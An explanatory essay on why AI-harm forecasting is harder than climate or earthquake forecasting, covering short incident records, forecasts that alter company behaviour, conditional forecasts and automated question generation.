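Physics explains why the climate is warming, and climate models estimate how much more warming a given amount of greenhouse gas will cause. The trend in AI capabilities is a curve fitted to test results, and researchers have no agreed curve for AI harm. There is no comparable theory to predict when capability growth will slow, and forecasters have already expected a slowdown that did not arrive on time.

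Climate forecasters also have a century of observations and a new winter every year, while AI forecasters have a few years of incidents, and each generation of models appears only once. They can't easily make up for this with hindcasts, since a language model asked to forecast 2024 may have been trained on text about 2024.

When the Climate Prediction Center redefined El Niño, it could recalculate the index back to 1950 because it had the old sea temperatures. Editors of an AI incident database can relabel old entries, but they can't recover incidents that went unreported in 2022. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), some listed incidents might not count as AI incidents, depending on the definition.

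Unlike the Pacific, people respond to forecasts. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its autonomous driving, and incidents returned to their usual level within a year. Abraham and colleagues also associate TikTok's August 2020 policy on deepfakes with a significant drop in deepfake incidents, although later international agreements had no such effect. A well-publicised forecast that gives a harm a 70% chance might lead a company to delay a model. If the delay helped prevent the harm, the forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.49.

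Media coverage can also raise the count by bringing in more submissions. Four days after an AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake fraud a default business model, *The Guardian* ran an article that described the post as a study.

One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, for example on developers introducing no new restrictions before the quarter begins, and to cancel it if they do. Before the outcome is known, the verifier has to decide whether the condition holds. If a company imposes restrictions halfway through a bad quarter, cancelling the forecast would remove the cases in which harm was rising.

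Oklahoma's earthquakes are a closer parallel to AI risk than the seasons are, because companies' decisions drove the earthquake rate too. The forecasters kept up with the changing rate by reissuing the forecast every year and counting small earthquakes.

### Shorter horizons and smaller questions

The usual way to deal with a short record is to forecast events that settle quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can calibrate forecasters on artificial general intelligence directly. This approach produces scores soon, but mostly for forecasts of capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were accurate in the short run did not differ noticeably from the others in their views about long-term risk.

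Another approach is to ask many small questions, which AI has made easy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used AI systems to write and resolve 1,499 questions. An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the answers and found four errors, two of them on questions that the system should have cancelled. That error rate is tolerable for ordinary questions but not for events with a 1% chance.

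A set of questions also provides less evidence than its size suggests when the answers depend on each other. With an average correlation of only 0.01, 1,499 questions are worth about 94 independent ones, according to the formula for river gauges. Questions about AI may be more closely linked, because one new model can settle dozens at once.

Abraham and colleagues propose having experts interpret the counts. To show how this might work, they read the AIID reports on self-driving cars for signs of new deployments. They identified Waymo's arrival, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023, and two of these matched important shifts in California's collision reports. But they already knew the history, so the test has the same weakness as an unfair hindcast. A panel would have to make such judgments in real time before anyone could score it.

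Minor incidents could be used the way the small earthquakes were. The tens of thousands of agent incidents that caused no known harm would be frequent enough to reveal a change in the rate within weeks, if companies kept disclosing them by the same rules. Forecasters would still have to assume a ratio of minor break-ins to serious ones, and companies have only just begun to publish the figures needed to check it.
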